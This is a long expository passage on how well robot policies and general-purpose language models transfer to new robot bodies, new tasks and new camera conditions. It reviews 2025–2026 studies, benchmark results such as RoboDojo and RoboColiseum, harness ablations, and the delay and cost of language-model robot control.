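Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA from September 2025, on three very different robots: ALOHA (two light arms), a pair of Franka industrial arms, and the humanoid Apollo. The training method, called motion transfer, is meant to align the robots' bodies and extract what their movements have in common. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes motion transfer as a new architecture and training recipe but gives few details, so other laboratories cannot easily check why it works.

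The paper does include an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It compares training on one robot's data, training on all three robots' data, and training on all three with motion transfer. The full method did best on every robot, but the source of the improvement varied:

- ALOHA already had plenty of data. Adding the other robots' data did little for it until the developers also used motion transfer.
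- The Franka arms had a moderate amount, and both the extra data and motion transfer helped.
- Apollo had the least. The extra data helped it more than it helped the other robots, but motion transfer added less, perhaps because a humanoid differs too much from a pair of arms.

Google DeepMind also tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, while the full method completed some of these tasks.

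The most striking result on new robots comes from π0.7, a policy that Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms and never on the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. Controlling a pair of UR5e arms, π0.7 succeeded at folding a shirt 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots but were also folding a shirt with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

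The policy adapted its movements to the new robot. On the small arms, people usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms. The human score measures first attempts, so the experts might well have outscored the policy with practice.

To control most new robots, a model still needs some data from them. Parada (2026) claims in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA small enough to run on a robot's own computer, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind released the model on 30 July 2026 and showed it working on three unfamiliar robots: the Dexmate, the Trossen and the inexpensive SO-101.

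The claim is about how little data the model needs, not how reliable it becomes. The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports how success rates on two of the robots changed as the hours of data per task increased.

| New robot | On-Device 2, least data | On-Device 2, most data | Previous version, most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 6.7% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
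| Dexmate | 24.4% | 75.6% | 33.3% |

On-Device 2 learns to control new robot bodies far better than its predecessor, but it still failed almost half the time on the SO-101. Google DeepMind also lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known weakness. Every arm in the π0.7 tests had a simple two-fingered gripper, so the evidence for skill transfer is good for robots with such grippers but much more limited for humanoids and jointed hands. Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have offered another way to control an unfamiliar robot.

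### New tasks

The evidence is weakest for new tasks. π0.7 could do some short tasks for which Ai and colleagues had collected no data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a cooker. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, and a person had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a planner on the coaching sessions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Teaching a task this way takes less work because nobody has to steer the arm, but the robot is combining movements it already has.

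Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. They add that nobody can be sure which tasks are unfamiliar, because a dataset this large may contain similar movements under another name. For example, appliances similar to the air fryer appeared in videos of people and in other laboratories' data.

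One experiment with π0.7 avoids some of this difficulty. It compared a version trained without the most varied fifth of the robot data with a version trained without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on short new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Variety therefore helped in a way that more data alone would not, as it did with the homes.

### Changes of camera, lighting and wording

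A policy can score well on a test by relying on details that have nothing to do with the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took ten models that did well on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and retested them, changing one kind of detail at a time. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
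|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |

*AnyCamVLA* (2026), a paper on adapting to new cameras, attributes the camera problem to VLAs working from flat pictures without knowing where the camera is. If the camera moves, the cup appears in a different part of the picture, and the reach the policy has learned for that part will miss. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes was 16.8%.

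Despite these failures, π0.5 succeeded in new homes, probably because its cameras were attached to the robot and so kept the same position relative to its arms. Moving a camera to a different shelf can disrupt a policy more than moving the robot to a new kitchen.

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's small loss from new wording did not reflect good language understanding. On one group of tasks, it did about as well when they deleted the instruction. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had always been to pick up alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup. The scene alone had been enough to identify the task, so training did little to make the models use the words. Fei and colleagues write that models tend to ignore instructions "completely", which is too strong as a general claim, since π0's performance fell by 33 percentage points with new wording.

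Studies from 2026 still find this problem. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (February 2026) reports that vision-language-action models could still make sensible grasping movements when objects appeared in random places, but often failed to choose the object named in the instruction. Ten times as many demonstrations brought no meaningful improvement.

Lighting changes have become less of a problem for the better models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) reports that π0.5 lost 0.8 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus when the lighting changed. The paper's own model lost 1.6 points, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

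Most of these figures come from simulators. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that real-world tests usually involve fewer than 15 attempts per task, too few to reveal where a policy fails. The team ran 2,331 real trials with different object positions, table heights and cameras. Choosing each new test where the result was hardest to predict typically required 20% to 40% fewer trials than choosing tests at random.

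Researchers are also trying to make robots less sensitive to changes in camera position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes training a policy on pictures of the same moment from different cameras, so that it learns to respond to each with the same movement. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) shows a real robot arm working while a person holds the camera and moves it. The remaining failures occurred mainly when the object was at the edge of the picture, the arm blocked the view, or the movement was out of reach.

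The best test from a developer of whether a robot follows the wording of its instructions required π0.7 to go against its training. Its data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar routine. It needed more help to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the data showed only the opposite direction. Words alone were not enough, but the robot succeeded when it also received generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

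## What a language model can do at each level of robot control

VLAs learn to move from large amounts of robot data. General-purpose language models are trained on very little of it, and until 2026 most researchers expected them to plan for robots but not control them. The usual reasons, listed in *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), are that the models are too slow, judge space poorly and don't understand physical cause and effect well enough. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states that a vision-language model cannot directly control a robot even with expert prompting. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, 2025) tested 24 models and found that they did well at high-level tasks but struggled with low-level manipulation, where the best, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%.

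In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a much more detailed test, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). They gave twelve models from five companies control of several robots and varied how much of the movement each model had to work out for itself. The results show where models failed to turn reasoning into movement shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. The rankings deserve some caution because Anthropic was testing its own models against competitors'. The failures it reports are easier to trust, since most of them involve its own models.

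### Four levels of control

| Level | What the language model produces | What handles each moment of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The next action, such as a torque (turning force) for every joint or a seven-number gripper movement | The language model |
| Writing a controller | A Python program that converts sensor readings into actions | The program |
| Training a policy | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The newly trained policy |
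| Steering a pretrained policy | Commands such as a walking speed, or changes to a movement that a VLA proposes | Mostly the pretrained policy |

Suppose a robot dog starts to tip to the left. Under direct control, the model has to detect the tilt in the sensor readings and choose new torques for all twelve joints. If it writes a controller, it has to foresee the problem and include a rule, such as pushing harder with the left legs the further the body leans. If it trains a policy, it can reward staying upright and let reinforcement learning find the rule. With a pretrained walking policy, the model only sends a speed and a direction, and the policy keeps the dog upright.

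The simplest simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, making a hopper move and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Berman and colleagues invented the pinball task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The harder tasks used two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 with 12 degrees of freedom and the humanoid G1 with 29, and a Franka arm doing kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. Most results come from 35 trials per model, and the main arm results from 200. The researchers also tried some models on a physical Go2.

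A legged robot needs about 83 commands per second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next action, so these results show what the models could do if they were much faster. They didn't pause it for the arm, which can hold still while it waits.

### Standing and balancing

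No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it set the torques, wrote a controller or trained a policy. The models apparently could not work out how to coordinate the robot's 29 joints to lift it off the ground. Slow responses can't explain the failure, because the simulator paused for each response when a model set the torques directly, and a finished Python program or trained policy runs without waiting for a language model. Newer Claude models did keep the robot balanced for longer when it started upright.

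The four-legged robot was easier. With Python controllers, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced but could not make it stand up. Even with a Python controller, Opus 4.6 never got the robot up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

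Only a few models balanced the robot robustly on their first attempt. The pattern was similar in the pendulum and pinball tasks, where older and newer models did about equally well on the first try but the newer ones improved much more on later tries. Much of the newer models' advantage therefore came from learning more from failed attempts.

On the simple tasks, nearly all models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller. To train a policy, a model must choose a reward, build a practice environment and wait for results, and a poor choice at any stage can spoil the outcome. The main exception was GPT-5.4, the only model that consistently trained a good pinball policy.

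### Reaching and grasping

An arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, so it is a better test of whether a model can turn camera images into useful movements. The model chose one gripper movement at a time. After each movement, it received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of any object.

The best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and many models completed none. Newer models got further before failing, and more often reached, touched and grasped the right object. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but made more mistakes and finished fewer tasks.

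One tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%, or from 3 attempts in 50 to 16. It placed a cursor, a small red X, on the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cursor and look up which object was under it and how far away that object was. Depth maps, which show distance as an image, made little difference, although they contain much the same information. With the cursor, the model got the distance to a chosen point as a number and didn't have to estimate it from a picture. Mythos Preview could evidently use a distance once it had one, so part of its weakness in direct control was in reading geometry from images.

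Models were also getting better at reading geometry from images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1, older Claude models did better, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were getting something from the images that the descriptions left out. In the tests reported in *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), information about the scene's geometry helped GPT-6 Astra more than any other change, and depth images were useful.

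Models also struggled with geometry when working with drones. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models had to write software that could find a person in an office and follow them with a drone. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and set a standard for each, based on what its engineers had achieved with the help of coding agents. The best models could reach the standard on four of them, though not on every run. On the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video, the best score was about 47% of the standard. When Claude Fable 5 controlled a real drone, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

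Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that success depends on how much of the work ready-made software does. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for simulated robot arms. In some tests, the models could use functions written by people that did most of a job in one call. In others, they had to combine basic functions that find an object in an image or calculate joint angles. Average success fell steadily as the researchers took the ready-made functions away. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the basic functions, testing and correcting their code, and reached 88.5% success. No model matched this on its first attempt. The basic functions were therefore good enough for the tasks, but the models could not yet combine them as reliably as experienced programmers who had time to debug.

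### Keeping track of position

A pretrained walking policy handles balance, so the language model doesn't have to. Berman and colleagues gave the models such a policy for the simulated Go2, along with a forward-facing camera. They set eleven tasks, including walking to a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the markers had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100. The models could complete simple routes but consistently failed when they had to keep track of their position for long.

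The most helpful aid was again numerical, a "compass" line of text that gave the robot's heading in degrees. It improved every configuration the researchers tried it with. A crosshair and a coloured depth overlay helped little. A camera view from behind the robot helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, mainly on tasks that required following the robot's own movements, but did not help Opus 4.6 or earlier models.

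In another task, the models had no camera and had to plan every command in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a harder course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands, not how to plan a route in general.

The models had the same trouble with the physical robot. None could walk it once around the office hallways using the camera alone. Some missed the opening to a corridor, while others wrongly judged that they had already turned into one and turned again. In one run, Opus 4.6 identified a small bin to the left of a crosshair in the centre of its view, judged that the way was clear and walked the robot into the bin, which it then dragged for a couple of metres. These trials were informal, but they show how a model can recognise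 an object correctly and still misjudge its position relative to the robot's body.

### Supervising a VLA

SayCan's planner called whole skills by name. Berman and colleagues gave a language model closer control over a robot arm. The MolmoAct VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it.

According to Lee and colleagues, MolmoAct first writes tokens that describe the depth of the scene, then marks up to five points on the image to sketch the gripper's path, and finally writes the movement as tokens. In its developers' own tests, it succeeded at 86.6% of LIBERO tasks after fine-tuning on demonstrations of those tasks.

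With MolmoAct's help, every language model did far better than under direct control but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. The language models often replaced MolmoAct's good movements with bad ones. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, despite being stronger overall, because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

This was a hard test for a supervisor. If MolmoAct succeeds 86.6% of the time on its own, perfect supervision can add only 13.4 percentage points, while poor supervision can lose nearly all of the 86.6. Berman and colleagues therefore created three new tasks in familiar scenes. MolmoAct could not do any of them on its own, so supervision could not lower its success rate. Over 36 attempts per model, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 added some successes, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share.

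Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also followed the VLA much less on the new tasks than on the familiar ones, which suggests that they could tell when it was failing. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it about equally often on both. However, the newer models often could not replace a bad movement with a good one, which is harder than recognising a bad one.

A language model can also call a VLA only when it needs one, without checking every movement. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two systems of this kind on altered LIBERO tasks. The VLA π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time on its own. Pigey, in which a language model chose between π0.5 and conventional tools for grasping and placing, reached 53.3%, and Harness VLA, which also learned from practice before the test, reached 87.7%. The VLA's own score may be too low, because *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues,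 2026) reports that the benchmark's software gave VLAs the original instruction even when the goal had changed, then scored them on the new goal.

Li and colleagues also report results for a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, controlling an SO-101 arm. Out of 60 attempts, it succeeded 21 times when it chose each movement, 40 times when it wrote code, and 51 times when its code left the grasping to a VLA. The VLA alone succeeded 32 times. Combining the model's code with the VLA had become better than using either alone.

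Berman and colleagues conclude from their results that a company that tests a language model for safety without robot software will underestimate what the model can do once somebody connects it to a competent controller.

### Thinking longer and reacting in time

Extra reasoning mostly didn't help. It made no major difference to the Claude models when they controlled the arm, with or without the VLA, and newer models did worse on the simple control tasks when they were allowed more reasoning. It did help GPT-5.4 on the legged robots, and Mythos Preview scored 54 on the navigation tasks at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 40 at its lowest. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better at medium reasoning effort than at low, but no better at high than at medium. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered questions about pictures.

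Reasoning also takes time. With high reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically needed 15 to 60 seconds per turn. An arm holding still above a plate can wait that long, but a robot losing its balance would fall before the model responded. Writing a controller or steering a pretrained policy avoids most of this delay, as Helix's small, fast network does.

### Programming a robot dog

A month before this study, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a physical robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. That result seems to contradict this study.

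The human times came from an August 2025 experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight Anthropic employees with little or no robotics experience split into two teams of four and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

In the 2026 experiment, a researcher connected a laptop to the robot dog, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 did everything else in three trials.

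| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The tasks included reading the dog's camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and writing a program to detect the ball. The people lost much of their time choosing between ways to connect to the robot, some of which had misleading instructions online. Opus 4.7 quickly found the best one. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team that had used Claude.

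This is a software engineering skill. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how the legs should move. The comparison was with two small teams of beginners, and experienced roboticists would probably have been much faster. The result is still useful because connecting to unfamiliar hardware takes up a lot of time in robotics.

Opus 4.7 failed at the one part of the project that required fine physical control. It could move the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams had not programmed this successfully either, though people steering the dog by hand could bring the ball back by watching it drift and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically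 capable of it.

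## Language models that control robots directly: results since September 2026

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues had language models choose a robot arm's movements directly, and the best one completed 5.5% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was far better at this. Williams writes that the following week an OpenAI robotics employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth painting was a good likeness. Other people posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a parking lot.

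People tend to post the attempts that work, so these videos don't show how often the model fails. Several research teams have since run hundreds or thousands of attempts under fixed conditions. Their results depended heavily on whether a trained policy helped with the movement and whether the robot's surroundings stayed still while the model computed its response.

### One attempt, step by step

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot. Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf (the positions below are invented).

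1. The harness gives Astra the instruction, a description of the task's stages and two tools. One tool moves the grippers, and the other gives up.
2. The harness adds three pictures, from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist. It also gives the joint angles, the position of each gripper and the number of steps left.
3. Astra writes a short note and requests a position for the right gripper, such as 42 centimetres forward and 25 up, with the gripper open. Anything it leaves out stays as it was.
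4. Ordinary software checks the request. If the arm can't reach that position, the software returns an error and Astra tries again. Otherwise, the software calculates how each joint should turn, and the arm moves.
5. The harness takes new pictures and reports how far the gripper ended up from the requested position. Astra sees that the gripper is two centimetres to the left of the cup and requests a correction.
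6. The loop repeats until the simulator registers success, Astra gives up, or the attempt reaches its limit of 100 model calls or runs out of steps.

No trained policy converts the model's commands into robot movements. The software in step 4 solves a geometry problem and contains nothing about cups or grasping. Zhang and colleagues also left out ready-made functions such as "pick" and "place", which would have done part of the job. Astra receives no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it has to estimate distances from the pictures. Each decision can take any amount of time, because the limits apply only to model calls and control steps.

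### Results on RoboDojo

Astra completed 22.5% of its 2,100 attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 published policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.9% with the same harness, and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.9% in a smaller test. Astra's success therefore can't be due to the harness alone.

Astra's overall lead over DM0.5 was small, but the results differed widely between tasks. Astra succeeded 31% of the time on open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for DM0.5, but only 4% of the time on precision tasks, compared with 17% for DM0.5. The table shows some of the most lopsided results.

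| Task | Astra | Best published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Astra never completed the mahjong task in 50 attempts, although in one it identified the right move, choosing the tile that matched its opponent's play. In one attempt to build a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. It also missed an object moving past on a conveyor belt.

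The comparison slightly favours Astra, which received a description of the task's stages that the published policies did not. It is still remarkable that a model with no policy beneath it could compete with robot-trained systems, though it failed in more than three quarters of its attempts.

In October, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* after more than 2,000 trials with a different harness. Astra again had no trained policy beneath it, and the simulated world changed only when it acted. It completed 26.9% of its RoboDojo attempts and 76% on another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. The team then designed tasks that were easy to understand but required exact alignment, or moving and turning an object at the same time. Astra's success rate on these tasks fell to 11.1%, good evidence that its main difficulty was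 planning the movement rather than understanding the request.

Showing Astra how to do a task has had mixed results. According to 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the roboticist Wenli Xiao gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra then did the task with a robot arm on the first try. But when Zhang and colleagues gave it one example before each of 340 attempts, its overall success rate fell. A demonstration can clarify a task, but Astra usually already understood what it was being asked to do.

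### How much the harness contributes

Some of Astra's weakness came from its harness, the software around it. Wang and colleagues started with the same harness as Zhang and colleagues and changed one thing at a time, testing each version on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. The scores in the table include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

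| Change to the harness | Score | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5% | not given |
| Keep every earlier picture | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Add readings from the grippers | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Add estimates of depth | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Let Astra calculate 3D positions with code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

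The original harness kept only the two most recent sets of pictures, so Astra had no picture of anything the arm was now hiding. The 0.8-second limit helped because the path-planning software occasionally swung the arm across the table, and Astra received no new pictures until the swing ended. Depth estimates reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts, even though they were often wrong by tens of centimetres.

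With all the changes, Astra's score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1, slightly above DM0.5's 24.8. Much of its apparent clumsiness in September was therefore due to poor information and infrequent checks. The final scores are probably a little too high, because Wang and colleagues used the same 111 attempts to choose which changes to keep. They found that most of the remaining failures were each specific to one task, such as a slipping grasp, so no single further fix is likely to remove them.

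Feedback and memory also mattered in another harness, Agent2Act, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When researchers removed reports of how far each movement had missed its target, Astra needed an average of 35.6 decisions per attempt instead of 16.7. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in only two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

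### Sharing control with a trained policy

In September 2026, the robotics company Galbot tested GPT-6 Astra both alone and together with trained policies (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026). When the two are combined, the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposes a chunk of 50 movements, and Astra either lets the robot carry out the first few or replaces them with a short correction.

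| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success rate | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten one-armed tasks from RoboLab, success rate | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

The RoboLab tasks mostly involve picking up the right object and putting it in the right place, and Astra needed little help from π0.5 with them. π0.5 had not been trained on those tasks, so its suggestions were often poor. On the RoboDojo tasks, which require two arms and more careful contact, a version of π0.5 trained for the benchmark supplied 86% of the movements. Astra's corrections made up the rest, and the resulting success rate was roughly three times the published rate for π0.5. In July, language models that supervised a VLA had usually made it worse on the tasks it had been trained on.

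With multi-fingered hands, Astra alone did much worse than π0.5. It sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. In one attempt, it wrongly reported that an egg lying on its side was standing upright. In the shared version, Astra's corrections accounted for only 12% of the movements but raised the score by 17 points. They often redirected the hand after a missed grasp or a drop, which depends more on detecting mistakes than on dexterity.

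The Galbot team also tested Astra on finding its way and on moving whole bodies:

- When following spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, Astra reached the goal in 92% of 50 attempts. It found a named object in 82%, though it often took long detours.
- A robot that had to drive to objects and handle them succeeded in 38.7% of attempts, with Astra and a trained policy sharing control.
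- On a humanoid benchmark, Astra beat older learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. Trained controllers coordinated the robot's body in all of them.
- On an obstacle course, Astra had to specify a walking robot's posture in detail from moment to moment. It failed all five times, although a trained controller converted the postures into forces.

Astra is therefore much better at directing a moving body than at working out how the body should move. Trained controllers helped in both humanoid tests, so a lack of help with balance can't by itself explain the failures on the obstacle course.

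### Four language models against robot policies

Other companies' models soon matched Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. All four used the Agent2Act harness, which converts the positions they choose into robot commands without a trained policy. Each attempt was again limited by steps rather than thinking time. The table includes Paimon, the best robot policy on the benchmark, and gives scores out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

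| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 |

Three of the four language models beat every listed robot policy at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. All four lost to every listed policy at general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting objects. Argon ran with less reasoning time than the others because its responses were too slow, so its scores may understate its ability.

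All four models scored zero at stacking bowls because they repeatedly failed to grip a bowl by its rim until they ran out of steps. Failures with a cooking pot had a different cause. The models recognised the pot but held it badly, and Huang and colleagues found that explicit advice on how to hold it improved the grasp. The models could make the movement but did not work out for themselves which one the pot needed.

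Poor camera images also made the models much worse at following instructions. When Huang and colleagues added noise, blocked part of the lens or dropped frames, Sol's score for following instructions fell by 77 points, Astra's by 32 and Opus 5.5's by 20. A robot in a real kitchen will often have a smeared or partly blocked camera, so these differences could matter more in practice than the small gap between the models' overall scores.

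### The humanoid test

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested language models with physical robot arms in October. In November it gave them a harder task, described in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, through a harness for coding agents, and could write programs as well as give commands.

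A model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. Unlike RoboDojo, this test measures whether a model can learn to use an unfamiliar body from a few tries.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. The conveyor result contrasts with one of the September tests, in which Astra missed a moving object, though the tasks and harnesses were different.

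Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. A separate controller usually handles a humanoid's steps, so this result is better evidence that the models can find a route than that they can coordinate legs.

The models mostly failed at household chores that involve awkward objects. Together, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Clothes change shape when touched, so a position that was right in the last picture may be wrong by the time the hand closes. An agent that scored 61% was therefore completely reliable at some tasks and could not do others at all.

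### Delay and cost

In most of these tests, the simulation paused while the model responded. When the Galbot team had Astra control a walking robot for 30 seconds, the run required 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, more than 300 times as long as the walk.

虎嗅 reports that in another experiment, run without a pause, Astra had to control a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands per second, and the robot ran for only five seconds because the model could not respond fast enough.

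Delays matter less for robot arms than for robot legs. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on physical robots without giving it examples to copy. It was reliable at simple picking and placing but succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall, and it never completed some tasks that required precise alignment. Its unsafe grips were also a greater concern on physical robots than in a simulator.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports better results on a narrower job at Toloka, an AI data supplier. Astra controlled a physical two-armed robot and succeeded 90% of the time on a test of choosing and handling the right object, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. The setup needed adjustments for Astra's delays, and each attempt cost about $5. A fixed list of movements can now limit a language model's performance. When Astra chose from ready-made movements described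 in text, as SayCan's planner did in 2022, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test.

Most of the tokens Astra uses are input tokens, because the harness sends it the whole history of the attempt, including the pictures, at every decision. Wang and colleagues found that a single attempt uses several million input tokens but only a few thousand output tokens. In the Galbot team's 50 RoboDojo attempts, Astra used 1.13 billion tokens when working alone, or about 23 million per attempt. Sharing control with the π0.5 policy cut the total to 625 million, though Astra still had to review the policy's proposals even when it left them unchanged.

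Roboticists disagree about whether these problems are temporary. Isola, at MIT, suspects that both delay and unreliability can be overcome. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, since it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot. A robot that depends on a distant data centre also needs a backup controller for when the internet connection fails. These objections are strongest for direct control of fast movements.

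### Where the skill came from

Astra's ability to control robots could be a side effect of general training on text, pictures, code and computer use. It could also come from robot recordings or simulator practice that OpenAI added to the training. If it is a side effect, it should keep growing as general models improve, whereas further gains from robot data may depend on collecting more of it.

The evaluations can't settle this directly. When Zhang and colleagues say Astra had no robot-specific fine-tuning, they mean that they did none for their tests. They could not check what was in OpenAI's training data.

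Several facts suggest that Astra's skill at controlling robots transferred from its general training. Williams notes that Astra was also much better than earlier models at 3D modelling, and OpenAI showed Astra's designs for a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Placing the parts of a transmission requires some of the same spatial knowledge as positioning a robot's gripper. According to Fried, Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run, so one would expect it to improve in many areas at once.

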